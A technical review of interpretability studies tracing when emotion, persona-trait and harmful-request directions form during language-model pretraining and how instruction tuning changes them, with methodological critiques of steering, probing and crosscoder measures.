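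Because both studies use Claude's stories, they show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it. If Claude's stories about related emotions resemble each other, some of the layout could come from the stories rather than from anything Gemma learned. Hollowell accepted this limitation to keep the comparison fair. If each model had written its own stories, nobody could tell whether a difference between models came from their representations or their writing.

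### How much is there before the first layer

The follow-up covers Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. For all six, Hollowell repeated the embedding-table test from the first study, which works as follows:

1. Look up each token's list of numbers in the embedding table, without running any layers.
2. Average these lists over each story from the 50th token onward.
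3. Subtract averages to get one vector per emotion, as before.
4. Remove the main components found in neutral dialogues, again using only the embedding table.
5. Compute the principal components of the 171 vectors and compare them with human ratings.

Because no layer runs, context has no influence. *Not happy* contributes the same numbers as *happy* and *not* in two separate sentences, and shuffling the words would leave the average unchanged. Here are the correlations with human ratings, at the embedding table and at a layer two-thirds of the way through:

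| Model | Valence, table | Valence, layer | Arousal, table | Arousal, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.485 | 0.711 | 0.125 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 0.485 | 0.764 | 0.128 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 0.507 | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 0.500 | 0.777 | 0.174 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 0.479 | 0.720 | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 0.479 | 0.772 | 0.178 | 0.578 |

The correlation with human valence ratings is already about 0.5 in the embedding table, before any layer runs. None of the arousal correlations there is statistically significant, so nearly all of the arousal axis depends on what the layers compute. The same pattern appeared with two other sets of human ratings.

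The valence result depends on the cleaning step. Without it, the correlation was below 0.08 in the four smaller models and about 0.38 in the two largest. Hollowell suggests that general properties of tokens, such as how common they are, dominate the first component until the cleaning removes them. But cleaning lowered the arousal correlation in all six models.

Some of the correlation could come from the stories' vocabulary rather than from the table having learned which words are pleasant. In a related test, Hollowell divided the 100 topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half with the same emotion in the other. Simple word counts identified the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time, which was as good as using the models' vectors. Claude evidently chooses different words for different emotions even when it can't name the emotions.

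A random embedding table would preserve some of these differences, because stories with different words would still have different average embeddings. Repeating the test on an untrained table, such as the one in the first Pythia checkpoint, would show how much of the 0.5 comes from training.

The rise from the table to the later layer might occur because the layers strengthen a valence direction already in the table, or because they build another one that happens to follow the same ratings. Hollowell did not measure which explanation is correct. Hollowell also raises the possibility that valence depends more on word choice and arousal more on the situation, but the study's tests can't determine whether this is true.

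### What instruction tuning changed in Gemma 2

Hollowell registered predictions for the comparison before extracting vectors from the five new models, including a minimum size, or *floor*, for most of the changes. A change below its floor would not count as an effect, even if it was statistically significant. These are the average changes from base to tuned across the three sizes:

| Measure | Average change | Floor |
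|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with valence | +0.056 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | −0.083 | 0.15 |
| Variation covered by first component | +0.04 points | 1 point |
| Variation covered by second component | −0.32 points | 1 point |
| Variation covered by third component | +0.15 points | 1 point |
| Cosine similarity of nine pairs of related emotions | +0.002 | 0.03 |
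| Stability of the layout across later layers | +0.014 | 0.01 |

Only the last measure exceeded its floor, and this was due to the final layer of the base 27B model, where the emotions are arranged differently than at earlier layers. Without that layer, the difference between the base and tuned models disappeared.

The floors make the effect of tuning look slightly smaller than it was. Hollowell set the floor of 0.15 as if the base and tuned correlations came from separate sets of emotions, but both used the same 45. A later analysis that accounted for this gave a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.091 for the rise in the valence correlation and −0.129 to −0.045 for the fall in the arousal correlation. Tuning therefore probably changed both slightly. Hollowell had predicted that the arousal correlation would rise, but it fell at all three sizes.

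These measures describe how the emotions are arranged relative to one another. If tuning had rotated all 171 vectors together, the numbers in the table would be the same, except perhaps the one that compares layers. So although Hollowell extracted new vectors from each model, the registered measures don't show whether the directions themselves moved, which Anthropic's comparison also left open.

Hollowell also tried a version of Anthropic's fixed-vector comparison, applying each tuned model's vectors to both that model and its base model. The two models' readings on 500 neutral dialogues correlated above 0.99 at all three sizes. Most of that agreement came from an average activation shared by every dialogue. With the average removed, the correlation was 0.83 at 2B and 0.95 at 27B, but −0.12 at 9B. A few coordinates with very large variation caused the disagreement at 9B, and excluding 21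 of them raised the correlation to 0.96.

The changes in these readings did not match Claude's. Across the 171 emotions, their correlation with Anthropic's published changes was −0.24 at 2B, 0.23 at 9B and 0.03 at 27B. *Reflective* rose sharply in Claude but was among the ten emotions that fell most in Gemma 2 27B. The methods differ, since Anthropic read a single token before the assistant's reply and Hollowell averaged over whole dialogues. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the two companies' post-training had different effects, but the shift towards brooding in Claude may be specific to Claude.

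Tuning moved some emotions more consistently than others. Hollowell lined up the valence–arousal plane of each base model with that of its tuned version and measured how far each emotion had shifted. At every model size, *regretful* was among the five emotions out of 171 that moved furthest, *guilty* was in the top six and *remorseful* in the top thirteen. At 27B, *vindictive*, *vengeful* and *spiteful* moved furthest. The rankings at 2B and 27B correlated at 0.81. Training an assistant to apologise might plausibly affect guilt in particular. Hollowell's test of whether moral emotions as a group had moved further was inconclusive because the analysis included only seven of them.

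Some evidence from outside the Gemma family suggests that concept directions survive tuning. Hollowell cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who extracted a direction for pain from 25 models. The direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and tuned models.

### Disagreements between open models

Other researchers have changed the method as well as the model, and their results agree less well. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) looked for the valence axis at almost every layer of two small models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both sets through both models.

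The highest correlations with valence were 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma 4, close to Claude's 0.81, but Apertus and Gemma 4 reached them at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation stayed near zero for the first half of the network and passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma 4, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories were used. With the Apertus stories, it had fallen almost to zero by layer 18.

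Gemma 4 may still represent valence after the correlation collapses halfway through. The correlation only measures whether the *largest* difference between the emotion vectors follows valence, so it collapses if another difference becomes larger, even when the valence information is still there. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar through the collapse, which supports this explanation.

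The same problem may help explain why valence seems absent from the early layers of Apertus even though Hollowell found it in the embedding tables of Gemma 2. The two studies also used different amounts of text, with nine stories per emotion in one and 1,200 in the other.

The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Gemma 4, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma 4, but with stories by Apertus it never rose above about 0.2 in either model. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. If so, a weak arousal axis might result from stories that vary too little in intensity just as easily as from a missing representation. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so these results can't show whether the directions existed at the end of pretraining.

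*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) included base models and compared two ways of extracting vectors for 20 emotions. In one, the model writes an emotional story and the researcher records the activations halfway through it. In the other, the model processes a passage someone else wrote. Jeong measured the average cosine similarity between the emotion vectors, where a lower number means the emotions are easier to tell apart. Writing gave lower numbers than reading in all seven models that allowed the comparison.

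The effect of instruction tuning depended on the model family. When the models wrote, tuning lowered the average similarity from 0.633 to 0.441 in Llama 3.2 3B but left it unchanged, at about 0.44, in Mistral 7B. When Llama read, the average fell much less, from 0.668 to 0.596. Tuning may therefore have made the emotions in Llama's stories more distinct without changing its representations of emotion nearly as much. Hollowell avoided confusing these two effects by giving every model the same text.

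Jeong also reports that opposite emotions never had a negative cosine similarity in these models, whereas happiness and sadness point in opposite directions in Claude. From this and similar results, Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models. But Anthropic subtracted the average over all emotions, while Jeong subtracted the average over neutral text.

The difference matters because all emotional text has something in common. Suppose the neutral average is $n$, emotional text of any kind adds $e$, happiness adds a further $v$, and sadness adds $-v$, with $e$ and $v$ perpendicular. Subtracting $n$ leaves $e+v$ and $e-v$, and their cosine similarity is

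$$\frac{|e|^2-|v|^2}{|e|^2+|v|^2}.$$

This is positive whenever $e$ is longer than $v$. If $e$ is 1.4 times as long as $v$, the cosine similarity is 0.32, which is what Jeong found for *happy* and *sad* in the small model SmolLM2. Subtracting the average of the two emotions instead would remove $e$ and leave $v$ and $-v$, which have a cosine similarity of −1. Jeong attributes the positive numbers partly to activations in these models crowding into a narrow cone, but the choice of what to subtract could produce them by itself. The strong valence axis that Hollowell found in Gemma 2 2B also suggests that Anthropic's method can work in a small model.

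Jeong's steering experiments give the most useful evidence on when emotion directions form. Steering raised the target emotion in all nine models tested, including base models, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. The smallest model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. When Jeong steered it from aggression towards calm, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041.

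OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, years before chat assistants like Claude existed, so GPT-2's emotion directions formed without the assistant text that complicates the comparison in Claude. A model can therefore acquire steerable emotion directions from older text, though Claude's may have formed differently.

### Depth in the network and time in training

Researchers often describe differences between the layers of a finished model in words that suggest training. For example, van der Ben and colleagues write about valence "emerging" at mid-depth and about "developmental trajectories", and Hollowell places a "readability onset" at layer 23 of Gemma 2 27B. A model runs its layers one after another each time it processes a token, which takes a fraction of a second, whereas training adjusts all the layers together over weeks.

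A direction in a late layer could form earlier in training than one in the embedding table. In Gemma 2, valence appears at an earlier layer than arousal, but only copies of the embedding table from earlier in training could show whether valence also formed first.

Comparing finished models can show only the latest point by which emotion directions had formed. The base model of Gemma 2 27B already has the general layout of emotions, so that layout formed before the end of pretraining. The same is true of the directions for calm and hostility that Jeong used to steer GPT-2. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 provide less independent evidence, because Google trained them to imitate a larger model's predictions and some of their layout may have come from that model.

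Finding emotion directions in a base model shows only that they formed at some point during pretraining, which for a model like Olmo 3 covers trillions of tokens. It doesn't show whether the direction for anger formed early or late, or whether valence came before arousal. Similarly, Anthropic compared Claude only before and after the whole of post-training, so the published results don't show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning made it more brooding.

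A base model's failure on a test is even less conclusive, because the failure may come from the test. In base Gemma 2 2B, the correlation with arousal was 0.499 at layer 17, the layer Hollowell had chosen in advance, and 0.656 at layer 18. A researcher who required a correlation of at least 0.6 would conclude from layer 17 that pretraining had not produced an arousal axis, and from layer 18 that it had.

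## Named emotions and traits followed through a training run

Researchers can find out when a direction formed during pretraining by repeating one test on checkpoints saved along the way. Three groups have done this for emotions or related traits in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the timing they found varied widely. One group found that anger became steerable 68% of the way through training, while another found that cruelty became steerable at 0.22%.

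### Six emotions in CrystalCoder

She and colleagues, whose anger result served earlier as an example of a steering test, followed anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. They took a CrystalCoder checkpoint every 15,000 steps and treated each one the same way:

1. They fine-tuned it briefly on dialogues so that it would answer a user.
2. They gave it pairs of short scenarios written by ChatGPT, such as someone cutting into a queue (anger) and a friend paying a compliment (happiness). Each prompt named its emotion and ended with a phrase like "The intensity of anger is:".
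3. They recorded the activation at the last token and subtracted one activation from the other within each pair.
4. They computed the first principal component of 256 such differences, and used it as the direction for the emotion.
5. They added this direction in the top ten layers while the model wrote a reply.
6. They asked ChatGPT to rate how strongly the reply expressed the emotion.

Anger and fear became steerable first. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and steering towards them still had a weak effect at the end of training. The model could write angry text on request before steering towards anger worked, so She and colleagues treat the two as separate abilities.

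They also measured how well each direction matched the activations on new scenarios. In the first 48% of training, the anger direction matched so poorly that it looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, the match was strong in the upper layers. The directions also changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next around the time steering began to work.

Steering also began to work late for directions that did not represent emotions. She and colleagues extracted directions from correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and used them to steer the model towards correct answers. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints. It began to help about 65% of the way through training for one set of questions, and at 90% or later for the other three. Something about the model or the method may therefore make steering in general start working late.

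### Weak points in the design

The fine-tuning was probably too light to create the emotion directions. The listed settings are 260 steps with four sequences per step of up to 512 tokens each, or about half a million tokens in total. But She and colleagues also say they used a tenth of their dialogue data, which would be 46 million tokens. Fine-tuning raised the checkpoints' scores on a multiple-choice science test by between 0 and 2.7 percentage points.

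But the early checkpoints may have had too little training to hold a conversation. In one example, a user insults the model and says they no longer like it. The base model continues with a notice about a new album, while a fine-tuned model thanks the user for the compliment. If early checkpoints also gave replies that didn't fit the conversation, steering could have failed for reasons unrelated to anger.

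The rating method favours late checkpoints. To keep the ratings comparable, every rating request included a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the model, as an example of a 10. The ratings therefore measured how close each checkpoint's replies came to the anger in CrystalChat's, so a mild or clumsy effect at an early checkpoint would have scored low.

The paper's description of its method gives a steering strength of 40 for all experiments, but its discussion of limitations gives about 10 for the Crystal models and about 3 for Amber. The discrepancy matters because the effect of steering in CrystalChat was nearly all-or-nothing. At a strength of 40, adding the anger direction in the last seven layers turned a polite reply into an abusive one. Adding the happiness or sadness direction in those layers did almost nothing, and each needed eleven layers to have a clear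 effect.

Anger therefore needed a smaller push than sadness even in the finished model. At a fixed strength, anger could have passed the test earlier than sadness even if both directions formed at the same time. So the order in which the six emotions passed is weak evidence about the order in which the model learned them.

Another problem is that She and colleagues' prompts name the emotion, so a direction extracted from them could partly encode the word *anger*. The results therefore can't show whether the model worked out the emotion from the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues, by contrast, kept emotion names out of their stories.

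### A change of data before the jump

CrystalCoder's training data shifted from mostly natural language to mostly code partway through pretraining. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a first phase of 345 billion tokens, about 95% natural language, and a second phase of 927 billion tokens, 63% code. A final phase added 100 billion tokens, mostly code.

She and colleagues place the jump at about 68% of all training steps. But the percentages they list for their checkpoints fit only the second phase. Their first entry, 7.00%, corresponds to 15,000 of that phase's 214,387 steps. If the 68% is on the same scale, anger became steerable after about 975 billion tokens, 345 billion from the first phase and 630 billion from the second. If it refers to all of training, the total is between 865 and 930 billion tokens.

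The first reading also means that the earliest checkpoint tested came after about 410 billion tokens of training. Anger might have been steerable during the first phase and lost this property when code was added to the training data. The jump at 68% would then be a recovery.

Other abilities did follow that pattern. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, Tao and colleagues saw the score fall from about 71 to 67 within the first 1,000 steps of the second phase. The score took about 70% of that phase to recover. The science-test scores that She and colleagues report for the base checkpoints were similar, staying between 41 and 43% from 28% to 70% of training and reaching 46% at the next checkpoint.

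Two findings count against this explanation. The model could still write angry text on request before steering worked, so the code had not removed its ability to express anger. She and colleagues also measured how well the directions matched activations in Amber, and the pattern resembled CrystalCoder's even though Amber's data mix did not change during training. The mix stayed constant because Liu and colleagues shuffled all 1.26 trillion tokens together before dividing them into 360 parts. But She and colleagues report no steering onset for Amber, so the comparison covers only the match between directions and activations.

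The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, also fell during the second phase, to about 1/64 of its starting value. Models often improve as the learning rate falls, so this could also have caused the jump.

### Four traits in OLMo 3

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) started much earlier in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they studied *persona vectors*, which are directions for behavioural traits, at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the first after only 4.2 billion tokens. The traits were *evil* (wanting to harm or manipulate people), *sycophantic* (telling people what they want to hear), *impolite* and *humorous*. None of these is an emotion, although the paper's definition of impoliteness includes a hostile tone.

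Runjin Chen and colleagues had developed the method for assistants, which follow instructions. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. They described Alex as cruel in one case, for example, and kind in another. The sentence might begin with Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

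GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 50 on both. They averaged the activations over the words the model had written and subtracted the average for the opposite trait. Then they added the resulting direction to the activations while the model continued new sentences with no description of Alex.

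They set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at each checkpoint, usually half, because these lengths varied a lot, especially early in training.

Steering worked from about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. After 21 billion tokens, the model without steering continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by saying that he produced things nobody else could. With the *evil* direction added, Alex decided to kill them, and the judge scored this continuation 89.5 out of 100. This is a selected example, however, and at the end of pretraining the *evil* direction raised the average score on such prompts by only 11 points, from 1.5.

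The traits developed at different rates. *Evil* reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens. *Sycophantic* and *impolite* were also fairly easy to steer at 21 billion, but *humorous* had only a weak effect at that point and was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because crude malice is common online and simple to express, while humour requires a better command of language. They didn't measure how often each trait occurs in the training data, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

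Two controls show that the effect was specific to the traits. The researchers steered with random directions of the same length, and with directions computed after shuffling the labels of the texts. Neither control had much effect on the scores for *evil*, *impolite* or *humorous*, and both often lowered the score for *sycophantic*. The real directions had effects three to ten times as large. Two people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's scores on 91% of the pairs they compared, although these pairs contrasted clearly high scores with clearly low ones.

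### Why 13 billion tokens is an upper bound

The directions had formed by 13 billion tokens and may have formed earlier, so this figure is an upper bound on when they emerge, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues call it a "lower bound."

At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or did not express the trait, so too little of it passed the filter for the method to average into a direction. A direction may have existed at 8.4 billion tokens that this method could not find. The *evil* direction already had close to its full effect at about the first checkpoint where the researchers could measure it, which suggests that it began to form earlier.

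Researchers could partly remove this limitation by extracting the direction from each checkpoint's activations on the same human-written passages, which doesn't require the model to write well. The steering test would still require readable output, so for the very first checkpoints, a better measure might be whether steering with the direction makes hostile words more probable as the next token.

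### What a cosine of 0.3 means

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0, so the earliest directions already partly resembled the final ones. The similarity then rose steadily, with most of the change early on.

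Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the *evil* direction from dialogues and from short stories. In the same finished base model, the directions from the three kinds of text had cosines below 0.5 with each other, yet each direction also steered the other kinds of text. Much of the angle between two directions can therefore come from differences that have little effect on steering, so we can't infer from a cosine of 0.3 how much the concept changed.

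Sampling noise probably lowered the early cosines too, because fewer texts passed the filter at early checkpoints. The split-half check described earlier would show how much of the change is real.

The content of the texts also changed. In both OLMo 3 and Apertus, the share of *evil* continuations in which someone causes harm for pleasure grew early in training. In OLMo 3, *sycophantic* texts became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect, but this did not happen in Apertus. An early direction and a late one may therefore represent somewhat different kinds of evil or sycophancy.

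### From the base model to the assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also took directions from the pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer the finished assistant. Even directions from the first 100 billion tokens worked, although later ones worked better. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the directions and changes how strongly the model expresses them.

The early directions could steer the assistant without being close to the final ones. For *evil*, the researchers used a steering vector 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. If its cosine with the final direction is 0.3, its component along that direction is about 0.17 times the length of a typical activation, which could be enough to change the output. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the two directions overlap, but it doesn't show how closely they match.

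They then compared the assistant after each stage of post-training:

| Stage | Effect on steering |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | weaker for *impolite*, stronger for the other three |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | weaker for *evil* and *sycophantic* |
| Reinforcement learning | small further reductions |

The fall for *impolite* makes sense, since the example conversations used in SFT are polite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise for *evil* to directions being easier to extract from a tuned model, but that can't explain why *evil* also rose when they steered the SFT model with directions from the base model. Different prompts could have caused the rise, since the researchers tested the base model on sentences to continue and the tuned models in a chat format. The fall after DPO is better evidence of an effect of training, since they tested both the SFT and DPO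 models in the chat format.

Steering may have less effect after DPO because the model has learned to suppress harmful output in later layers or to refuse, even if the direction itself hasn't become weaker.

Apertus gave results broadly similar to OLMo 3's from its first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), through the end of pretraining. The directions already worked at that first checkpoint, so the test can't show whether they formed as early as in OLMo 3. *Humorous* was easier to steer in Apertus, which suggests that its late development in OLMo 3 was not a general rule.

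The two models differ mainly on *evil*. In one, the early direction still worked after post-training, but in Apertus, directions from before the 13-trillion-token point of its 15-trillion-token pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant.

### Harmful requests in the same model

In a report on the online forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace followed directions for harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, including the random starting weights. They computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence, hate speech and financial crime, by taking the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests.

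These directions separated new harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly before training, when the model's weights were random. Even a random network gives different words different activations, and the harmful and harmless requests came from two separate datasets.

Maruyama and Pace then made the test harder in several ways:

- They had a language model rewrite the test requests in different words. At the early checkpoints, the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum, so the rewriting had not removed every clue.
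- They used harmful requests from another dataset, with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. The random model now scored close to 0.5, and the scores rose during training in roughly the way one would expect from learning.
- They also tried harmless versions with a different sentence structure. Early scores became suspiciously high again, which means that the directions could pick up on sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

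Testing only on requests similar to those used for extraction would have put the onset at step 0. A probe's score is therefore poor evidence of when a direction forms unless researchers also try other datasets and the random model.

The directions for the seven categories made their large shifts at nearly the same times, though they never merged into one, and the privacy direction stayed separate from the rest throughout. The average activation for harmless requests also shifted at those times, so Maruyama and Pace conclude that training was reorganising the activation space as a whole.

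The method may exaggerate how closely the categories moved together. All seven directions come from comparing requests in one dataset with requests in a second, so any general difference between the two datasets is part of every direction. Each trait in the persona study had its own positive and negative descriptions, which may be one reason the traits developed less uniformly.

The directions changed most between the base model and the SFT model. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless requests throughout pretraining but did worse on post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 (335 billion tokens) onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models.

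The steering results point to a similar stage of training. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant and counted how often it refused requests. The earliest directions made the assistant incoherent or had no reliable effect, even after they adjusted for the length of the activations. From about step 100,000, or 420 billion tokens, adding a small amount of the direction changed the refusal rate predictably. Because they tested only six checkpoints, this effect could have begun well before that step.

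Refusal is also an indirect measure of harmfulness. Adding the direction made the assistant refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered refusals only a little. A model may represent a request as harmful long before it learns to refuse it, which is one reason to treat refusal directions separately.

### Why the dates differ

Percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because the models trained on very different amounts of text. From 0.22% to 68% is a factor of about 300, but in tokens the factor is about 75:

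| Source | Model | Direction | First success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | *evil* | 0.22% | 13 billion |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Apertus 8B | *evil* | 1.4%, first available | 210 billion |
| Maruyama and Pace | OLMo 3 7B | harmful requests | about 7% | 420 billion |
| She and colleagues | CrystalCoder | anger | 68%, probably of the second phase | about 975 billion |

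The two OLMo results differ by a factor of about 30, even though they come from the same model with the same training data, so the difference must come from the concept or the method. The first study measured cruelty in ordinary prose, while the second measured an assistant's refusals of harmful requests.

The choice of concept probably explains less of the gap between OLMo 3 and CrystalCoder. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer towards hostile rudeness, which is close to anger, after 21 billion tokens of training. Model size also explains little of the gap, since both models have about 7 billion parameters.

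The extraction method could matter more. She and colleagues took the activation at the end of a question about intensity, just before the model gave a rating. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took activations while the model was writing text that expressed the trait, which is also the model's task in the steering test.

Principal components can also miss a weak signal that a difference of means would partly detect. Suppose that each pair's difference contains the same signal plus independent noise of equal size in each of 4,096 coordinates, and that there are 256 pairs. Standard results for large random datasets give these approximate cosines between the estimated direction and the true one:

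| Signal, relative to the noise in one coordinate | Principal component | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

So even if a signal grows steadily, its principal component is useless until the signal reaches a certain strength, then improves abruptly, much as the anger direction did. Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, which makes it even easier for the first component to align with noise. But She and colleagues note that directions computed from differences of means can match activations in a similar pattern, so this effect can't be the whole explanation. They didn't compare how well the two kinds of direction steer the model.

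The fixed steering strength is another possible explanation, since the same strength has a larger relative effect at later checkpoints if activations shrink during training. In OLMo 3, Maruyama and Pace found that average activations grew briefly at the start of training and then shrank. The same may have happened in CrystalCoder, although nobody has reported its activation lengths. Adjusting for length did not make the earliest harmfulness directions effective in OLMo 3, so it might not make the early anger directions effective either.

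The two groups also judged success differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted any reliable increase over the unsteered text, whereas She and colleagues rated replies against the finished model's anger, so a small effect could count as a success in the first study but go unnoticed in the second.

The 68% figure is poor evidence that models learn anger late. The study behind it probably began after 410 billion tokens of training and shortly after a large change in the data. It also used a fixed steering strength and a demanding judge. The OLMo result is stronger because it has early checkpoints, controls and adjusted steering strengths, but it covers traits, not emotions.

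### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by studying anger alone in OLMo 3, Amber and CrystalCoder, including checkpoints from CrystalCoder's first phase. At each checkpoint, they would extract the direction with both methods, steer with both a fixed and an adjusted strength, and use a judge that doesn't see the finished model's output. The explanations predict different results:

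| Cause of the late onset | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Principal components | The difference of means steers CrystalCoder well before 68%. |
| Fixed steering strength | The jump disappears when the strength follows activation length. |
| The judge | Early checkpoints show a small but reliable effect under the new judge. |
| Code in the data | Anger is steerable late in the first phase, fails early in the second and then recovers. Amber shows no such dip. |
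| The concept | In OLMo 3, anger becomes steerable much later than *evil* under the same method. |

Testing whether code was the cause would also require training a model. Tao and colleagues suggest repeating the second phase without code to see how code affects reasoning, and the same run would be useful here. It might not have to be long, because the HellaSwag score fell within 1,000 steps. If anger is steerable at the end of the first phase, two runs of about 4 billion tokens, one with code and one without, could show whether code makes steering fail.

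## Features found without naming the concept first

Some researchers use an algorithm to find recurring directions in a model's activations, follow each one through training, and only then work out what it responds to. They have followed tens of thousands of directions at once this way, mostly in Pythia models. The researchers in the previous section instead chose a concept first, such as anger or cruelty, and tested for its direction at every checkpoint.

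### Breaking activations into features

These algorithms assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. In an angry sentence about a bill, the activation for one word might be three times a direction for anger plus twice a direction for money, while thousands of other directions contribute nothing. A *sparse autoencoder* learns such a collection, or dictionary, from a large sample of activations. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is active for a token, and its decoder multiplies each direction by that strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activating many directions at once. Each direction in the dictionary is a *feature*, and researchers find out what it responds to by reading the passages where it is most active.

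Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint makes features hard to track from one checkpoint to the next, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in another. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features, so matching features by resemblance leads to errors.

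### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the *crosscoder*, a dictionary that covers several layers or models at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. They run the same text through every checkpoint, so each token $x$ has an activation $a_c(x)$ at each checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder computes one shared set of feature strengths $f$ from all of them, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own decoder:

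$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\, a_c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_c(x) = D_c\, f(x) + b_c .$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, and column $i$ of $D_c$, written $d_{c,i}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. Feature 500 is now the same feature at every checkpoint, but its direction and length can change. Training minimises

$$\sum_c \lVert a_c - \hat a_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i\,\lVert d_{c,i}\rVert\big).$$

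The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises each feature by the size of its contribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The length $\lVert d_{c,i}\rVert$ is the *decoder norm*, which Ge and colleagues use to measure how strongly a feature exists at a checkpoint. The simplest case shows why this works. With no penalty and a single feature that is either on (1) or off (0), the best decoder vector is a difference of means, the average activation with the feature on minus the average with it off. For checkpoints A and B in the earlier example, the decoder norms would be 0.2 and 2, the distances between the angry and calm means. If a checkpoint's activations don't change with the feature, the norm is 0.

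The penalty distorts this measure. The simplest version, L1, grows in proportion to the contribution. In the one-feature case, it reduces every norm by the same amount and sets any norm smaller than that amount to zero. If the reduction is 0.3, the norm at B falls to 1.7 and the norm at A falls to 0. A researcher would then conclude that the feature was absent at A when it was only weak.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this error when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many features with a norm of zero in the base model were actually present there. In other cases, the crosscoder had rebuilt the same information in the base model from a different set of features. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, so it has little effect on strong features. It still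 applies to weak ones, and a feature is weakest around its onset.

They also checked the decoder norms against probes. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations, when the feature was active. The probe's error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.867. The norm is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a feature is decodable, but like a probe's accuracy, it can reflect vocabulary alone.

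### A turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. They took activations from a middle layer. The crosscoders had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

Most features follow one of two patterns. *Initialisation features* are already present in the randomly initialised network. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline slowly. They make up the majority of features in the first two layers of the small model. *Emergent features* begin to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and peak at various later steps. A few appear only late in training. The start of this growth is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512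 and 2,000.

Once formed, most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. If that share refers to all 32 checkpoints, it is close to the maximum for a feature that appeared at step 1,000, because 11 checkpoints come before that step and 21, or 66%, remain.

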